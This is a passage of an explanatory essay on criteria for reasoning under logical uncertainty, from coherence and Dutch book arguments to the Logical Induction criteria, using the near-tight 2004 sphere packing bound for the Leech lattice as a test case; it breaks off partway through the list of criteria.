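# Criteria for reasoning under logical uncertainty, and whether they cover inference from near-tight mathematical bounds

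## Why ordinary probability leaves no room for doubt about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. More thinking or computing could remove it without any new observation of the world. A mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but cannot tell whether a conjecture follows from them is logically uncertain, and so is a programmer who has a program's full source code but has not run it. Statisticians and philosophers have written about logical uncertainty since at least 1950. More recently, it has been taken up by researchers in agent foundations, a field that studies idealised models of agents that reason and act. Much of their work consists of proposing criteria, which are properties that a good method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements ought to have. They need such criteria because standard probability theory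 permits no doubt about any mathematical statement that has a proof, even if nobody has found the proof.

### A coin toss and a digit of π

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference between logical and ordinary uncertainty with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer may know exactly which algorithm the computer runs and still be unable to predict its output. If the input depends on a coin toss she did not see, her uncertainty is ordinary, and she has to look at the coin because thinking harder will not help. Her uncertainty is logical if the computer works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, because she already has all the information that determines the answer but has never calculated that digit.

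In practice people treat the two situations much alike. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, asks for the digit of π at position 10^100 and expects readers to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 1/10. That number is a credence, a degree of belief on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). It seems right even though the digit is fixed and nobody has proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π in the long run. Someone who was nearly sure the digit was 9 would need to give a reason.

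Mathematicians hold more sophisticated credences of the same kind. Before anyone tries dividing it, a large number N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime, because that is the density of primes around N. For a 100-digit number, the chance is roughly 1 in 230. Credences in famous conjectures also change without a proof. In the discussion under Yuan's essay, the philosopher David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about how to recognise a three-dimensional sphere. Morgan recalled in 2004 that experts had no settled view of it until William Thurston included it in a much broader conjecture and found evidence for the broader one. Most of them then believed both, although Thurston's evidence had no direct bearing on Poincaré's claim.

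Morgan called this paradoxical. Corfield disagrees, since mathematicians commonly speak of their beliefs growing stronger or weaker. He also gives a calculation that bears on a separate puzzle, why a theory should gain credibility when it is found to account for an already known fact. In his example, someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and she is 50% sure that it is right. A friend points out that if she sets the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Corfield puts the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this test at 0.1. Bayes' theorem, the usual rule for revising credences, then raises her confidence to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. She already knew the area of a ring, so she has learned only a consequence of her own formula. The 0.1 is debatable, but anyone who has checked their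 own algebra will recognise the reasoning, even though standard probability theory, strictly speaking, doesn't allow it.

### Coherence and logical omniscience

The prohibition comes from coherence, which means obeying the laws of probability over all sentences, mathematical ones included. Yuan gives the laws in a compact form. Write P(A) for a reasoner's credence in the sentence A:

- P(A) = 1 if A is a tautology, such as "it is raining or it is not raining".
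- P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

Take a reasoner who accepts the axioms of arithmetic with credence 1, so that two sentences count as equivalent when each follows from the other with the help of those axioms. Let D be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, and suppose that D happens to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues need only three lines to show what follows:

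1. D is a theorem, since calculating the digit proves it, and so "1 + 1 = 2" implies D, as every sentence does.
2. Whenever A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B).
3. Hence P(D) is at least P(1 + 1 = 2), which is 1.

Line 2 follows from the laws. If A implies B, then "A and B" is equivalent to A, so the third law gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and the last term cannot be negative. If the digit is not 7, the same argument applied to "not D" gives P(D) = 0. A coherent reasoner's credence in D must therefore be 1 or 0, and cannot be 1/10.

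The argument holds however long the calculation is, so it also applies to the digit at position 10^100, or to a theorem whose shortest proof would fill more paper than exists. Coherence therefore implies logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of her beliefs. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, shows how far this idealisation is from real life. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues used it as their opening example of a conjecture with plenty of evidence and no proof. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had developed with the AI model Claude. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. A coherent reasoner would have been certain of the hypothesis when Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.

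In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1950) considered the claim that the millionth digit of π is a 7. He thought it natural, at least for betting, to give this a probability of about 1/10, but conceded that his own theory, like most others, ruled that judgement out. His remedy was to require two equivalent sentences to have the same probability only once the reasoner has seen that they are equivalent, an early example of the weakened forms of coherence that later writers developed. Good also thought the problem mattered in practice, because chess players and applied mathematicians save time by assuming things they consider very likely. For instance, when three successive terms of a convergent sequence are close together, people commonly assume that the latest is close to the limit. They are using numerical closeness in place of a proof, since a sequence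 can change slowly for a long time before it gets near its limit.

A coherent reasoner can doubt only sentences that the axioms she accepts neither prove nor refute, which is rarely the kind of doubt people have when they wonder about a digit of π. By a theorem that Yuan credits to the logician Haim Gaifman, she is in effect unsure which of the structures satisfying those axioms is the real one. Theorems hold in every such structure, so she cannot doubt them. One sentence she can doubt is the statement that the axioms of arithmetic are free of contradiction, which Kurt Gödel showed they cannot prove unless they are contradictory.

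Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. Logicians call this a universal, or Π1, statement, meaning that it has the form "for every n, A(n)", where a computation can check each instance A(n). To check a given even number, one only has to try the primes below it. If the conjecture is false, checking the even numbers in order will eventually disprove it by reaching one that fails, but if it is true, the search will go on forever without proving it.

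A coherent reasoner learns nothing from the search. Every true instance of the conjecture is a theorem, so she was certain of it before anybody checked. Her credence in the whole conjecture must be 0 if it is false and 1 if it is provable from the axioms. If it is true but not provable from them, any credence is coherent. In all three cases, the first billion successful checks leave her credence unchanged because she had already taken their results into account. Human mathematicians do draw encouragement from such checks, but coherence provides no guidance on how much they should draw.

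### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s. It treats credences as prices. Someone whose credence in A is 0.6 regards 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if A is true, and will buy or sell at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets that she considers individually fair but that together lose her money whatever happens. Suppose she has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. A bookie sells her both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one of them pays, so she loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. According to the argument, anyone whose credences break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, and this is a mark of irrationality.

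Now suppose her credence in D, the claim about the digit of π, is 0.1, and the bookie has calculated the digit. If it is a 7, he buys a ticket from her for 10 cents and collects a dollar. If it is any other digit, he sells her a ticket for 10 cents and never has to pay out. He profits either way, and he can do the same with every theorem he knows and she doesn't.

A bookie who had peeked at a coin would also win by being better informed, but a bet against him could have won if the coin had landed on the other side. A bet on the wrong digit loses in every possible course of events, because the digit could not have been different. Taken literally, the argument therefore makes a credence of 0.1 in D as irrational as the two bets on the weather. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare logic to a tree that grows from its axioms. On their account, a reasoner is safe only if she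 knows all the consequences of her beliefs, since anyone who has explored a branch that she has not can make a Dutch book against her.

This looks more like a fault in the argument than in the person who gives a distant digit a credence of 1/10. Demski and Garrabrant remark that human mathematicians do not seem to find uncertainty about mathematics any harder to live with than uncertainty about the world. But if we drop immunity to all Dutch books as a standard, we need another one, and simply assigning the credences that seem natural is not enough. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, shows why with a bet on whether the 10^100th digit of π is odd. The bettor gives odd and even a credence of 0.5 each. One of the two is false, and in classical logic a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that she will win a billion dollars. So she has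 credence 0.5 in something that implies a billion-dollar prize, and she ought to pay up to 500 million dollars to take part. Her mistake was to give credence to an impossibility and still draw every conclusion that logic allows from it.

L. J. Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, argued in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967) that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even when the computation costs more than the prize is worth. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected, but admitted he could not prove, that any attempt would end in paradox. Good had been more optimistic, and thought he could rebuild his own theory by altering one axiom.

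### Reasoners smaller than their world

Demski and Garrabrant think that logical omniscience is more than a harmless simplification, because it hides what needs explaining. They illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. His mind can hold the entire game, and he can be unsure only about which game he is playing. Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she is part of the world she reasons about and smaller than it. A complete model of that world would have to contain a complete model of Emmy, which would take up as much room as Emmy herself. Even if she knew the true laws of physics and the universe's exact starting state, she could work out only a few of the consequences, and those roughly. She would then have no empirical uncertainty, but she would be logically uncertain about nearly everything.

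More memory and time would not fully solve this. Demski and Garrabrant point out that no computable assignment of credences is coherent over a theory as rich as arithmetic. This follows from a form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that no program can generate a consistent extension of the axioms that decides every sentence. Suppose a program could calculate coherent credences to any precision. It could then go through the sentences of arithmetic in order and accept either each sentence or its negation, keeping the credence of the conjunction of all accepted sentences above 0. The third law guarantees that at least one of the two choices does this, and the program could find such a choice by calculating precisely enough. The accepted sentences would then form a consistent and complete extension of arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem says no program can generate.

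According to Demski and Garrabrant, if a reasoner compromises by starting with incoherent credences and correcting them whenever a new proof comes in, her credences swing back and forth instead of settling. This happens because no computable hypothesis agrees with all the consequences of the axioms, so she never had a correct hypothesis to converge on.

The difficulty also affects reasoning outside mathematics. To evaluate a scientific hypothesis with Bayes' theorem, one has to know how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, which requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a practical example from the study of programs that can read each other's source code. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may have to decide how to deal with it before anyone has proved what the program will do, and to decide, it needs a degree of confidence about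 the program's behavior.

Mathematicians often face a milder version of the same demand when someone proves part of what they believe. Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs lie exactly 2 apart, and Garrabrant and colleagues say that Zhang's theorem tempted them to believe it a little more. They ask how much more belief would be justified, and whether anyone can quantify the increase. Zhang's distance was in the tens of millions, far from the conjectured 2.

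In 2004 mathematicians had a far tighter bound, for sphere packing in 24 dimensions. They had proved that no packing is more than about two parts in 10^30 denser than the one based on the Leech lattice, a highly symmetrical arrangement of points, and they were nearly sure that no packing is denser at all. Does any criterion for reasoning under logical uncertainty require, permit or explain that confidence?

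## The test case: the Leech lattice and a gap of 10^-30

A sphere packing is an arrangement of equal balls that may touch but do not overlap. Its density is the fraction of space the balls fill, and the sphere packing problem asks for the highest possible density in each dimension. In the plane, the highest density is about 0.907, with circles in a honeycomb pattern. In three dimensions it is about 0.740, which grocers reach when they stack oranges in pyramids. Both patterns are easy to guess but hard to prove optimal. In *A Conceptual Breakthrough in Sphere Packing*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2016) writes that in most higher dimensions nobody can even guess the best arrangement. Dimension 24 is one of the few exceptions.

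### The Leech lattice

A lattice is a regular grid of points, made up of every point one can reach from the origin by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few fixed vectors. Balls centred on these points, each with a radius of half the shortest distance between points, form a lattice packing.

The British mathematician John Leech found his lattice in the 1960s. De Laat and Vallentin explain in *A Breakthrough in Sphere Packing* (2016) that he started from the Golay code, a set of 4,096 strings of 24 binary digits that engineers use to correct errors in transmitted messages. Any two strings differ in at least eight places, so they yield well-separated points in 24 dimensions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sphere Packing Solved in Higher Dimensions*, Leech had already sent an article on the resulting packing to press when he noticed that more balls would fit in its holes. Filling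 them doubled the density. In the finished packing, each ball touches 196,560 others.

The Leech lattice also has a shorter description that doesn't use the code. Among 24-dimensional lattices with one point per unit of volume, it is the only one in which the square of every distance between points is an even whole number and no two points are √2 apart. Its distances are √4, √6, √8 and so on, so the shortest is 2 and the balls have radius 1. Since there is one ball per unit of volume, the density equals the volume of one ball, which is π^12/12!, or about 0.0019296.

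Densities this low are normal in high dimensions, because the best possible density falls roughly exponentially as the dimension rises. The best known density in 23 dimensions is about 0.0019053. In Cohn's table of records, which covers dimensions 1 to 36, the density rises only from dimension 23 to dimension 24.

### The linear programming bound

Any packing gives a lower bound on the best density. An upper bound is harder to get because it has to hold for every possible packing. *New upper bounds on sphere packings I* (Cohn and Elkies, 2003) gives a way to turn a single function into such a bound. The method uses the Fourier transform of a function f, written f̂, which gives the strength of each wave that makes up f.

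Let f be a smooth function on n-dimensional space that dies away quickly at large distances, and let r be a positive number. Suppose that:

- f(0) = f̂(0), and both are greater than 0;
- f(x) ≤ 0 whenever x is at distance r or more from the origin;
- f̂(y) ≥ 0 for every y.

Then no packing in n dimensions has a density above the volume of a ball of radius r/2. The smallest r these conditions allow gives the best bound. Optimising a quantity subject to linear constraints in this way is called "linear programming".

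The proof for lattice packings is short. Take a lattice Λ, scaled so that its shortest distance is r, and let V be the volume of space per point. The Poisson summation formula, a standard theorem of Fourier analysis, equates the sum of f over Λ with 1/V times the sum of f̂ over a partner lattice Λ*, the dual of Λ. Hence

f(0) ≥ sum of f over Λ = (1/V) × sum of f̂ over Λ* ≥ f̂(0)/V.

The first inequality holds because every point of Λ other than the origin is at least r away, where f is zero or negative. The second holds because f̂ is never negative, so dropping every term except the one at the origin cannot increase the sum. Since f(0) and f̂(0) are equal and positive, V must be at least 1. The packing therefore has at most one ball of radius r/2 per unit of volume, as the theorem states. A slightly longer version of the argument covers packings that repeat a whole cluster of balls, and since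 these can get arbitrarily close to the best density, the bound applies to all packings.

This method drops nearly every term in the Poisson formula, so it gives the exact density of Λ only if all the dropped terms are zero. This requires f to vanish at every nonzero point of Λ, and f̂ at every nonzero point of Λ*. The Leech lattice is its own dual, so both functions must vanish at the distances √4, √6, √8 and so on, with r equal to 2. The sign conditions require both functions to touch zero without crossing it at each of these distances, except that f must change from positive to negative at distance 2.

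Cohn calls a function of this kind magic. If one exists in dimension 24, the Leech lattice is optimal. It is easy to give either f or f̂ the right zeros, but very hard to do both at once, because any change to one function alters the other. Cohn and Elkies conjectured in 2003 that magic functions exist in dimensions 2, 8 and 24. In dimension 8, the candidate for the optimal packing was E8, another highly symmetrical lattice.

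### How small the gap was

Cohn and Elkies had no magic function, but they searched by computer for functions that came close. They built each one from a polynomial, forced it to have eleven zeros where it touches the axis without crossing, and moved the zeros around until r stopped shrinking. In dimension 24, the resulting bound was 1.0007071 times the Leech lattice's density. The best earlier bound was 1.27241 times that density.

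Cohn and his student collaborator Abhinav Kumar then improved the search. In 2004, in *The Densest Lattice in Twenty-Four Dimensions*, they announced the bound used in this test case: no packing in 24 dimensions is denser than the Leech lattice by a factor of more than 1 + 1.65·10^-30. Their function uses a polynomial of degree 803. Their computers took about a month to find it, but an ordinary personal computer could check it within an hour using exact arithmetic. The full proof appeared in 2009.

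Quanta Magazine gave a single figure for both dimensions, a possible improvement of at most 10^-28 percent, or one part in 10^30. This is roughly right for dimension 24 but not for dimension 8, where Cohn and Kumar, in *Optimality and Uniqueness of the Leech Lattice Among Lattices*, limited the possible improvement only to a factor of 1 + 10^-14. That gap is about 10^16 times as large. Close bounds are usually harder to get in higher dimensions, but Cohn and Miller (2016), in *Some properties of optimal functions for sphere packing*, explain that the bound is closer in dimension 24 because Cohn and Kumar needed the extra accuracy there and spent much more computer time on it. The figure of 10^-30 therefore depends partly on when they stopped computing.

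Cohn and Kumar needed this accuracy to prove that the Leech lattice is the densest lattice in 24 dimensions. Their bound implies that any lattice at least as dense must have exactly 196,560 vectors of almost the minimum length, at almost the same angles to one another as in the Leech lattice. Such a lattice can only be the Leech lattice or a slightly distorted copy of it. But any small distortion that yields another lattice lowers the density, so it must be the Leech lattice itself. The near-tight bound led to a proof here because Cohn and Kumar could also show that no other lattice close to the Leech lattice is as dense.

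They could not extend the argument to packings that are not lattices. Nobody knew whether small irregular distortions might raise the Leech lattice's density, and their counting could miss a few balls with unusually few neighbours. Nobody could dismiss non-lattice packings in advance, because in 10 dimensions the best known packing is not a lattice and is more than 8% denser than the best known lattice. So after 2004, any packing in 24 dimensions denser than the Leech lattice had to be a non-lattice packing, and denser by less than two parts in 10^30.

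### Why mathematicians were so confident

The bound kept falling as people computed more. Cohn and Miller replaced the search with a method that fixes the zeros in advance, which allowed much larger calculations. With 100 zeros their gap in dimension 24 was about 6·10^-18, with 200 it was 1.2·10^-27, and with 600 it was 7.3·10^-51. They did not verify these figures in exact arithmetic, but considered them beyond reasonable doubt.

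| Bound | Gap in dimension 8 | Gap in dimension 24 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best before 2003 | 0.012 | 0.27 | proved |
| Cohn and Elkies | 10^-6 | 7.1·10^-4 | proved |
| Cohn and Kumar | 10^-14 | 1.65·10^-30 | proved |
| Cohn and Miller, 600 zeros | 6.3·10^-60 | 7.3·10^-51 | computed |

Bounds that improve at first may not converge to the exact value, though, and Cohn and Miller found an example in their own work. They had first tried putting the zeros exactly where a magic function must have them. In dimension 8, the bound improved until there were 40 zeros, when it was within one part in a million of E8's density. It then got worse, and with 130 zeros it came out at 0.916 times E8's density, which is impossible for a valid upper bound. They remark that someone who saw only the first 40 steps could reasonably have predicted convergence to the exact value. Moving the more distant zeros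 outwards fixed the problem. Even if the improved method had eventually failed too, the bounds that Cohn and Kumar had proved would still have held, but the gap would have stopped shrinking.

Another piece of evidence came from the kissing problem, which asks how many equal balls can touch a central one without overlapping. In 1979 Andrew Odlyzko and Neil Sloane, and independently Vladimir Levenshtein, used a closely related linear programming bound to solve it in dimensions 8 and 24. The answers are 240 and 196,560, achieved by the E8 and Leech lattices. A bound of 196,560.9 would have been enough in dimension 24, because the answer must be a whole number, but the method gave exactly 196,560. In most dimensions it does not give a whole number, and Cohn and Elkies note that it seems to be exact only in dimensions 1, 2, 8 and 24. Their own packing bound appeared to be exact in the same four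 dimensions. Anyone who knew this had a reason, independent of the size of the gap, to expect the packing bound to be exact.

The Leech lattice is also highly symmetrical. It has about 8.3·10^18 symmetries that keep the origin fixed, and John Conway used them to discover three new "sporadic" groups, a small family of finite groups that fit none of the general patterns. This is weaker evidence than it may seem that the lattice is the densest packing, because in most dimensions nobody knows whether the densest packing is orderly at all. De Laat and Vallentin also point to the related problem of covering all of space with overlapping balls while keeping the overlap as small as possible. In dimension 8, slight distortions of the E8 lattice do this better than E8 itself, although E8 is more symmetrical.

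Cohn and Miller's data supplied the most specific clue. Near the origin, a magic function in dimension 24 would have the form 1 − c|x|² plus smaller terms, and they could compute c to many decimal places without having the function. It came out as 2.62765567765567765567…, with the block 765567 repeating as far as they printed it. If the block repeats forever, c is the fraction 14347/5460. The corresponding number for the Fourier transform was 205/156, and in dimension 8 the two were 27/10 and 3/2. They found no pattern in the next coefficients. Still, one would not expect simple fractions from functions that merely happen to come close to an exact bound, so the fractions suggested that the computer was approximating a specific function with its own formula.

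Cohn wrote afterwards that the calculations had left no doubt that magic functions existed. He also acknowledged that the inference could have failed, because the bound might have agreed with the Leech density for a hundred decimal places and then differed from it. He thought this implausible to anyone with faith in the beauty of mathematics, but added that such faith is not proof. Neat guesses do sometimes fail. In dimension 16, the computed optimum for r² is about 3.0253, not the 3 that the magic values of 2 in dimension 8 and 4 in dimension 24 might suggest.

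Experts were confident that the Leech lattice was the densest packing in 24 dimensions before the gap shrank to 10^-30, so their confidence cannot have depended on that figure. Cohn and Elkies called the lattice "undoubtedly" the densest when their own bound still left a gap of 0.07%, and Cohn and Kumar used the same word in 2004. They already knew about the kissing numbers and the lattice's other properties, and the smaller gap confirmed what they believed. A newspaper reader who hears only the figure has much less evidence, and it is harder to say whether the figure alone should convince them.

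### The proofs and their computer-checked versions

On 14 March 2016 the Ukrainian mathematician Maryna Viazovska posted a proof that E8 is the densest packing in dimension 8. She constructed the magic function from modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions that number theorists had long associated with lattices. A week later, *The sphere packing problem in dimension 24* (Cohn, Kumar and colleagues, 2016), which Viazovska co-wrote, used the same approach to prove that the Leech lattice is the densest packing in its dimension and that no other repeating packing is equally dense. Its magic function has exactly the coefficients that Cohn and Miller had conjectured. The team had used these conjectures to find one of the function's two main ingredients, and only later saw how to derive it without them.

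A computer has since checked both proofs. In March 2024 Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began translating the proof for dimension 8 into Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every logical step. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports that the translation was finished in February 2026. Gauss, an AI system from Math, Inc., completed the last part in five days, working from the human team's plan and roughly 20,000 lines of code.

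Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026) announced both results. The company told Scientific American that it gave Gauss only the published paper for dimension 24, and that the system produced around 120,000 lines of Lean. According to the Lean community's *The Sphere Packing Project*, the project's maintainers endorsed the AI-written code for dimension 8 after confirming that Gauss had not altered any definitions and had relied only on Lean's standard axioms, and after running a separate checking program.

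Hariharan and colleagues quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who wrote that the correctness of Viazovska's result "was never in doubt" and that the participants in this work wanted to understand it better and build tools for later projects. The inference of 2004 therefore reached a true conclusion. One success cannot show that the reasoning was sound, since a lucky guess would also have been correct.

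### The question on LessWrong

The Quanta article said that, with an estimate this close, it seemed clear that the two lattices must be the best. In 2016 a reader discussed this claim on LessWrong. The reader found it reasonable and thought that most people would reason the same way even without knowing what the Leech lattice was. This is an inference under logical uncertainty, and the reader asked whether any known criterion for such reasoning covered it.

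One reply compared it to the Gaifman condition, under which credence in a universal statement should approach 1 as more of its instances pass a check. Each improvement in the bound resembles another successful check. Another comment mentioned a somewhat stronger requirement, that one should expect sequences to be simple rather than complex.

But the same commenter thought that many formal schemes lacked a way to estimate numerical quantities. A method that learns by predicting the next item in a sequence of true and false statements has no reason to treat a remaining interval of width 0.001 differently from one of width 10^-30 until it has seen a case in which a bound closed completely. People do treat them differently, and the commenter thought a good method should too. This objection is central to the test case because the width of the interval was the only evidence the article gave.

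As a remedy, the commenter suggested telling the method which class of objects the Leech lattice belongs to, so that it could treat earlier members of the class as samples from a distribution it is learning. This would match human intuition very well, but the commenter called it cheating because the choice of class comes from outside the method. Cohn's tables show how much depends on that choice. The linear programming bound appears to be exact in only four of dimensions 1 to 36, which makes exactness look rare. But in each of the other 32 dimensions the bound is at least 5% above the best known density, so somebody who compares dimension 24 only with cases in which the gap is tiny will expect the gap to close.

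A sceptic questioned in reply whether the number meant anything, since quantities in high dimensions are deceptive and a ball of radius 1 in 24 dimensions has very little volume. This objection would be serious if the figure of 10^-30 were a plain difference between two densities, because all densities in high dimensions are small, and so the differences between them are small even when the bounds are poor. In dimension 36, the upper bound is 52 times the best known density but exceeds it by only about 0.00003. The bound in dimension 16 is much tighter, at only 1.7 times the best known density, yet the difference is about 0.01, over 300 times greater.

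Cohn and Kumar's figure avoids this problem because it is a relative gap. They divided the upper bound by the Leech lattice's density of about 0.0019, so the small volume of the ball cancels out. The absolute gap is about 3·10^-33. High dimension makes a small relative gap harder to achieve, because density grows with the 24th power of the balls' radius. The bound before 2003 was 27% too high, though it overestimated the radius by only 1%. Cohn and Kumar had to bring the radius to within 7 parts in 10^32 of its ideal value to get the density to within 1.65 parts in 10^30.

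## The seventeen criteria collected in 2016

Researchers have never agreed on what would count as a solution to the problem of logical uncertainty. Many have instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have and looked for connections and conflicts among them. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen of these criteria from earlier work, so their list is a good place to look for one that covers the inference about the Leech lattice.

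In slides for a talk on the same work, Garrabrant and colleagues ask how likely it is that the tenth digit of √10 is a 7. A sensible person might say 10% after a minute and 1% after a day, and would reach 0% if she could think forever. Starting at 50% would be worse than starting at 10%, but the laws of probability give no basis for preferring 10%, because they rule out both answers.

### Computation and consistency

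Criterion 1, computable approximability, requires that a computer program be able to produce the credences and refine them over time. The program never finishes, since a reasoner can always learn more by thinking longer, but it must give Goldbach's conjecture some credence now and improve it later. The idea goes back at least to Good's 1950 book. The criterion excludes a well-known proposal by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and his colleagues, because no program can approximate the credences they define.

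Criterion 14, efficiency, is that the program should be fast enough to use. A program that needs longer than the age of the universe to give a credence about one digit of π meets criterion 1 but fails this one. Garrabrant and colleagues connect efficiency with Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality and with Scott Aaronson's argument that any solution must draw on complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory computations need. Criterion 15, decision rationality, is that the reasoner should be able to focus on the claims that matter for a decision and stop once the right choice is clear. Savage made a similar point in 1967, that someone with a one-dollar bet on a distant digit of π should not spend a thousand dollars computing it.

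Two criteria weaken the coherence requirement so that a limited reasoner can meet it. Criterion 2, coherence in the limit, applies to the beliefs she would reach if she could think forever. For example, her credence that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 can start anywhere, but it must converge to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. Gaifman first formalised this in 1964.

Criterion 2 alone allows a reasoner to be certain of contradictory claims. If a program outputs a single number, she could be 100% sure that it will output 0 and also 100% sure that it will output 1, until she runs it. Criterion 3, approximate coherence, forbids this. Once she has seen that the program cannot output both numbers, her credences in the two claims must add up to at most 1, even if she can't yet run it. Good's altered axiom was an early version of this criterion, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed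 another in 1967.

### Frequencies

Criterion 4 concerns statistical patterns. When a reasoner knows nothing that bears on a mathematical claim, her credence should match the rate at which similar claims are true. The usual example, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to Savage, is a credence of 10% that a particular distant digit of π is a 7.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a less obvious example. It uses a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion 3s. Probably nobody will ever learn the first digit of this number. But it is a power of 3, and mathematicians have proved that a fraction log₁₀ 2 (about 30.1%) of the powers of 3 begin with a 1, a pattern called Benford's law. The only reasonable credence that the first digit is a 1 therefore seems to be about 0.301.

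A lot depends on which sentences count as "similar". The same paper has an algorithm that looks for a reference class, a set of similar sentences whose record can serve as a guide. The class must be simple to describe, and it must not contain an easily recognisable subset whose sentences are true at a noticeably different rate. For instance, if the odd-numbered sentences in a sequence were true more often than the even-numbered ones, the algorithm would have to separate the two. The algorithm is too slow to be useful in practice, and its designers did not try to make its credences coherent in the long run.

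Three of the paper's seven authors, including Garrabrant, belonged to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. MIRI reported in *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* that its researchers could achieve either logical consistency or sensible frequencies, but had trouble getting both from one method.

Criterion 5 is calibration, which means that about a fraction p of the claims the reasoner gives credence p should turn out true. If 80% of the claims she considers 30% likely turn out true, her credences are unreliable. Garrabrant and colleagues date this idea to Pascal or earlier.

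### Caution and breadth

Under criterion 6, non-dogmatism, a reasoner should not hold "extreme beliefs" about mathematics without "a basis in proof". Garrabrant and colleagues explain that Bayes' theorem can never move a credence away from 0 or 1. A mathematician with credence 0 in Goldbach's conjecture would stay at 0 however many even numbers turned out to be sums of two primes. Hutter and his colleagues make the same point in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012) and call non-dogmatism crucial to Bayesian reasoning. In logical uncertainty, the criterion goes back to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

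Criterion 7, uniform non-dogmatism, extends this caution to whole theories. Arithmetic has infinitely many standard axioms. If a reasoner gave each new axiom a credence of 1/2 on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, her credence in the first ten together would be below 1 in 1,000, and it would approach 0 as more axioms were added. For every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, Criterion 7 requires this combined credence to stay above some fixed positive number, however many axioms are included. Abram Demski stated the criterion formally in 2012, although Savage and Hacking had already taken it for granted.

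Criterion 8, universal inductivity, is that a reasoner with enough time to think should predict at least as well as the ideal predictor in Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory. For example, after a long run of alternating 0s and 1s, she should expect the alternation to continue. Solomonoff's predictor gives some probability to every sequence that a program could produce, and more to the simpler ones. It does as well as any computable predictor, apart from a limited amount of error, but no program can carry it out exactly.

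### Evidence and self-trust

Under criterion 9, approximate Bayesianism, the reasoner should have conditional credences that roughly obey Bayes' theorem. One such credence is how likely a claim about prime numbers would be if the Riemann hypothesis were true. Corfield's calculation about the cone, in which a successful check raised a credence from 50% to 83%, is an example of this kind of reasoning. The criterion is approximate because, as Good and the philosopher Clark Glymour both saw, only a logically omniscient reasoner could be perfectly coherent and perfectly Bayesian.

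Glymour also posed the problem behind criterion 17, the use of old evidence. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory could not explain. When Einstein's general relativity explained the drift, they counted this as strong evidence for the theory. An ideal Bayesian would have considered general relativity from the start and taken the drift into account as soon as astronomers observed it, so the theory would have gained no further support from explaining it later. Criterion 17 is that old evidence should count when a limited reasoner thinks of a new theory that explains it.

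*On the mechanical creation of mathematical concepts* (2025) suggests how mathematicians might satisfy both criteria. It models their beliefs as a network of statements joined by implications. Confidence can pass backward along an implication, so someone who proves a consequence of a conjecture becomes more confident in the conjecture. The 2004 bound fits this model because it follows from the claim that the Leech lattice is the densest packing.

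Criteria 10 and 11 are about the reasoner's view of her own beliefs. Criterion 10, introspection, requires that if she knows something, she also knows that she knows it. For example, someone who is 90% sure of Goldbach's conjecture should be able to report that figure. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed this criterion in 1962, but Garrabrant and colleagues are not sure it is desirable. People may know things without being aware of it, and it isn't clear how many levels of such self-knowledge a reasoner should need.

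Criterion 11, self-trust, requires a reasoner to expect her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones. For example, a mathematician who plans to spend a year on a conjecture should trust the opinion she will hold at the end of the year over her current one. Garrabrant and colleagues trace this criterion to David Hilbert's search, around 1900, for a logic that could prove its own reliability. Gödel later showed that strong forms of self-trust are impossible for formal proof systems, though human mathematicians seem to manage a weaker form most of the time.

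### Bets, instances and false suppositions

Criterion 12, approximate inexploitability, is that nobody should be able to run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. De Finetti's original standard requires logical omniscience, so Hacking and, later, the philosopher Ellery Eells called for a weaker one. Someone who assigns credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain still fails the weaker standard, since any bookie can notice the mistake. A reasoner does not fail it just because a bookie with a billion years of computing time could win bets against her.

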